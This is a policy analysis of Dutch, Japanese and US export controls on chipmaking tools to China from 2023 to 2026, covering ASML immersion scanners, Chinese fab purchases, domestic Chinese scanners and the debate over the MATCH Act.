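On 6 September 2024 the new Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that the Netherlands would also control the less accurate immersion scanners. She cited security, saying that technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The legal text, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), added an item for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The control took effect the day after the announcement, leaving no time for a last round of purchases.

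After this, the 0% rule no longer applied to scanners shipped from the Netherlands, though the ordinary 25% threshold still did. BIS did not have to amend anything, because the exemption from the 0% rule depends on the exporting country's list and the footnote about Japan was only informational. ASML cited section 734.4(a)(3) when it announced that it would apply to the Dutch government rather than the US government for licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i.

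ASML now needs a Dutch licence to supply the 1980i with 5% US content to the 14 nm logic fab, the DRAM fab or the 28 nm fab. Previously it needed an American licence for the 14 nm logic fab and no licence for the other two. More sales therefore need permission than before, but Dutch rather than American officials usually decide. The Dutch government stressed that it would assess each application individually and that the measure was not an export ban. It could in principle approve a sale to an advanced logic fab that BIS would have refused.

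ASML called the measure a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands expands chip equipment controls, ASML expects no impact* (2024). The Dutch government expected only nine extra licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. One licence can cover several scanners, as ASML's licence for 2023 did, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of scanners involved.

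Japan narrowed its scanner entry on 8 September, one day after the Dutch widened theirs by raising the overlay limit to the American figure of 2.4 nm. Japan had controlled immersion scanners regardless of overlay, but now controlled only those with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less. METI explained in its briefing on the amendments, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), that it had looked at other countries' latest controls and wanted a level playing field.

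METI revised several deposition items at the same time, and most of the new wording follows the US rule. It extended its control on cobalt electroplating to electroless plating, as BIS had done at a commenter's request. Another item covers machines that deposit the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage. All three governments describe these machines partly by the temperature at which a container of chemicals can operate. Japan and the Netherlands had set this at more than 45 °C in 2023, while BIS chose more than 30 °C. By September 2024 both allies had adopted the US threshold.

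### Coordination or pressure?

Nakagawa and colleagues and Jiji Press both described the Japanese measure as following an American request to Japan and the Netherlands, but there is good evidence that Japan's part in it was real cooperation. METI proposed its list after exchanging views with allies and like-minded countries and gaining their understanding, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). The United States had controlled some of the deposition tools since October 2022, but Japan listed the etchers, cleaning tools and immersion scanners before BIS did, and its scanner entry was initially broader. A government that was merely giving way to pressure would probably have done less, and later. It is also hard to see how the lists could agree on so many temperatures, pressures and dimensions unless officials had shared drafts.

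In June 2023 the Dutch government chose a limit that did not restrict exports of the 1980i to China. Less than four months later, BIS asserted jurisdiction over sales of the scanner to advanced logic fabs, based on American content too small to count under the ordinary rule. Under the exemption, the Dutch could either list the scanner themselves or leave the decision to Washington. XM described the October 2023 restriction as unilateral and the Dutch takeover of that control as a practical step that should ease tension between the governments. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Dutch were trying to take the initiative instead of following the United States.

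Klever's security argument may well have been sincere, since the 1980i differs so little from a machine already on the Dutch list that it poses much the same risk. But the argument does not explain the timing very well, because the 1980i was no more accurate in September 2024 than when her predecessor left it off the list. American pressure better explains why the Netherlands added it then.

In return, the Netherlands regained the power to decide on licences for its most important exporter, without formally adopting the American presumption of denial. To qualify for the exemption, a country must put the scanner on its control list but does not have to promise to refuse licences. BIS could still rewrite the exemption if it disliked how the Dutch used that freedom.

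## Later rules, results and the dispute over a wider ban, December 2024 to December 2026

The October 2023 rule left the Dutch and Japanese governments to control exports of most machines made in their countries. In December 2024 BIS extended US jurisdiction to many more foreign-made tools, but it exempted both countries. Since April 2026 members of Congress have been trying to close that gap, and the argument depends heavily on what Chinese fabs have bought and built in the meantime.

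### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, though exporters had until the end of the month to comply with most of it. It created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools, which puts certain listed machines built abroad and bound for China under US jurisdiction if US technology, software or tools helped to make them. The rule also covers listed machines that contain an essential component, such as a chip, that nobody could have made without US technology. Nearly all chips are made with some American tool, and every modern etcher and scanner needs chips to run, so the rule covers nearly all of the listed machines.

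BIS then exempted shipments from some thirty partner countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A Korean toolmaker may now need an American licence for a machine with no American parts. The new rule changed little for ASML and Tokyo Electron, as long as they shipped from their home countries.

A second foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods for particular companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 names to the list at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), and applied the rule to nine of them and to seven companies already listed. It also put controls on 24 more types of tool, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that feeds data to AI chips.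 The new names partly met exporters' requests for a list of advanced fabs. For other customers, BIS gave exporters eight new warning signs.

Most of the October 2023 rule stayed in force. BIS amended the tool list and the definition of advanced DRAM but kept the control on goods for advanced fabs, the restriction on US persons and the special provision for mid-range immersion scanners. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the December text again, in a rule mainly about the checks that chip manufacturers and packagers make on orders for AI chips.

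### What Chinese fabs bought

The five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Using the companies' own sales data, the committee found that most of this revenue came from state-owned enterprises, whose share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold slightly less to restricted Chinese companies in the first months of 2025 than before.

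These totals include much equipment for making older chips, which the rules allow, and some that Chinese fabs bought early because they expected new controls. The totals show that the controls did not reduce China's overall purchases in the first two years, though they don't show that anyone broke the law. The committee also found that companies not yet on the Entity List had stood in for listed ones and received American tools that the listed companies could not buy.

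The best available count of scanners comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), which wants to end all sales of immersion scanners to China. CTS estimates that China has received 343 immersion scanners since 2012, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). Of these, 270 are ASML's NXT:1980i, the model just outside the original Dutch limit. Chinese firms bought about 90 of them in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total, or roughly €65 million each.

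If that is right, two thirds of the 1980i machines in China arrived after the October 2023 rule took effect. The 2025 purchases also came after the Dutch government began to require licences for the model. WinFuture cautions that nobody can check the estimate against ASML's published accounts, and that some of the machines may no longer be running. The estimate is consistent with China's share of ASML's deliveries, which was 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

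The Dutch government evidently approved many of these sales. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House hearing that the Netherlands lets certain Chinese firms buy the 1980i for older chips. But the same scanner can print a 28 nm chip in one exposure per layer or a 7 nm chip in several. CTS puts the machine's overlay at 2.5 nm, which is the error between two different machines. A fab can work to the lower dedicated chuck figure if it sends each wafer back to the same scanner, but wafers then queue for one machine while others stand idle.

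The stricter Dutch limit seems to have worked better. CTS counts only 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines in China. Chinese fabs spent so heavily on the weaker model that they would surely have bought more of these two if they could.

### What the fabs make with them

Neither Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, nor Huawei, its best-known customer, publishes its output of advanced chips, so the evidence comes mainly from finished products. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describes Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro as the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025. SMIC made it for Huawei's flagship phone. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared the chip's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

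SMIC has gone further with immersion scanners than many people expected. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that Chinese fabs are approaching the 5 nm class by exposing layers repeatedly. This method results in larger chips, more defects and longer production times, and experts doubt that another step would be worthwhile.

The gap is wider in AI chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats Huawei's shortfall as evidence that the controls are working.

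SMIC's lag behind its foreign rivals is evidence that export controls work, but mostly evidence about earlier controls rather than the October 2023 rule. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, which forces SMIC to use repeated exposures that raise its costs. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in the same year. SMIC would be well behind its rivals even if BIS had never issued the October 2023 rule.

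The rule's effect should show up in the number of advanced chips China makes, because it limits the etchers, deposition tools and scanners that a fab needs to expand. That number matters a good deal because China can narrow the gap in total computing power by running more of its weaker chips, though this uses more electricity (CNAS 2025). On Feith's ratios, a data centre needs five to eight Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia, before counting what it loses by linking so many together. The rule probably holds down production, since an advanced Chinese fab can't easily get new American tools. But equipment purchases are up by two thirds, so it is hard to say by how much, and the scanner provisions look like the weakest part.

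### Scanners built in China

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, puts planned output at roughly five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first machines were to go to SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the DRAM maker CXMT.

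Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The company was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of about $1 billion and seems to have absorbed engineers from two older Chinese scanner projects. One of those projects, Yuliangsheng, already had a machine on trial at SMIC in 2025.

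Five machines is a small number to call "mass production". Even 20 a year would be less than a quarter of the 1980i scanners that CTS thinks China bought in 2025, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's annual output at 130. More importantly, nobody has disclosed the Chinese scanner's overlay or how many wafers it handles in an hour. A machine with an overlay of 4 nm could serve a 28 nm line but be nearly useless for 7 nm chips.

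Some observers expect China to have a competitive machine by 2030, while AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published a month before the reports from Shanghai, points to the mid-2030s for commercial immersion scanners. The July news is a reason to move that date forward somewhat, but not to assume that Chinese fabs can do without ASML in the next few years. James finds Chinese toolmakers much further along in etching and deposition, so the American limits on those tools may become ineffective sooner.

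### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would replace much of this patchwork of scanner controls with a ban on sales to all of China. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and a U.S. Senate version followed on 13 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would also write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law, so that the Commerce Department could not lift them by itself. Its sponsors later scaled it back but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

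Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls through the foreign direct product rule, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. All the important foreign tools depend on some American technology, so a company that broke the rule could face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of that technology.

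The MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling its 1980i to any of the three Chinese buyers from the example of December 2023: a 14 nm logic fab, a 17 nm DRAM fab and a 28 nm logic fab. Dutch officials now decide on all three sales. Unlike BIS's special scanner provision, the ban would cover memory as well as logic, and what a fab said it was going to make would no longer matter. An ally could not keep its exemption simply by listing the scanner and then approving sales.

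Servicing is the other large gap. The October 2023 rule lets Americans who work for allied companies service machines in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML may do basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that would raise performance much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. ChinaTalk found the House and Senate bills similar, differing mainly in tone, but by November they differed on servicing. The Senate version would end servicing of immersion scanners already in China, according to @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*.

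The bill had not become law by early December 2026. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reported on 5 December that its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence authorisation act and pass that act before the holiday recess. Negotiators could still change the wording.

### Would a wider ban work?

In *DUV Immersion Lithography*, CTS argues that continued sales would let China close the gap in AI chips. It proposes stopping new sales everywhere in China but restricting parts and servicing only for advanced fabs. *The Lithography Loophole*, from the American Enterprise Institute, also favours a countrywide ban and limits on servicing.

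The phrase "close the gap" goes too far. According to Feith, China's best AI chips have been falling further behind America's, including during the years when Chinese fabs were buying the most scanners. China also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule restricts. But new scanners take time to install and tune, and they increase the number of chips a fab can make, not the quality of each chip. There is a good case that another 90 scanners a year would let SMIC make many more 7 nm chips. A licence that relies on the buyer's promise to make only older chips is weak protection when the same machine can also make advanced ones.

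ASML replies that a ban would defeat its own purpose by speeding up China's own toolmakers. China provides about 20% of the company's sales this year, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10% of ASML's revenue in 2028.

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that Beijing made lithography a national priority long before the American controls. Aishengna reached production while ASML was still selling scanners to China in large numbers. Chinese toolmakers evidently did not need a ban to get started, but they have lacked customers. A fab that can buy a 1980i has little reason to risk its production on an untested machine, and a ban would remove that option. So ASML is probably right that a ban would help its Chinese rivals, but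 Chinese fabs would first have to get through several years of scarcity. Supporters of the bill may find that trade acceptable, because they think the next few years of AI development matter most.

@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, objects that if ASML has to abandon about 350 scanners, Chinese engineers will be free to service them, take them apart and collect the machine data that ASML uses to improve its designs. Even the fabs that own the scanners can't see this data today. @lithos_graphein argues that some exports should continue because they keep Chinese competitors out of the market, and says that even Nikon, whose immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced fabs.

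Part of this is persuasive, because a fab has every reason to keep its scanners intact while ASML maintains them and much less reason once they start to fail. But China already has the machines and could have taken a few of the 343 apart to study them, and copying a part's design is much easier than making the part to the same precision. The Nikon comparison is also weaker than it seems, because Nikon has to compete with ASML and a Chinese firm under a full ban would not. It's also unclear how long the scanners would run without ASML's parts. If they failed quickly, China would lose advanced production well before it learned to replace them. These points apply much more to the Senate's service cut-off than to a ban on new sales, and Congress could ban new sales without cutting off service.

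The Dutch government regards the bill as an unacceptable extension of American law to Dutch companies, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government's position. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should settle export controls by consultation and not have them imposed. The bill would indeed impose them, since the 150 days end in an American control whatever the allies conclude. The Dutch position would be stronger if Dutch licensing had produced similar results, but the CTS figures suggest that it let through about as many 1980i scanners in 2025 as China had bought the year before. According to 葉, a senior European official said that the White House, when asked about the bill, replied only that it was Congress's initiative.
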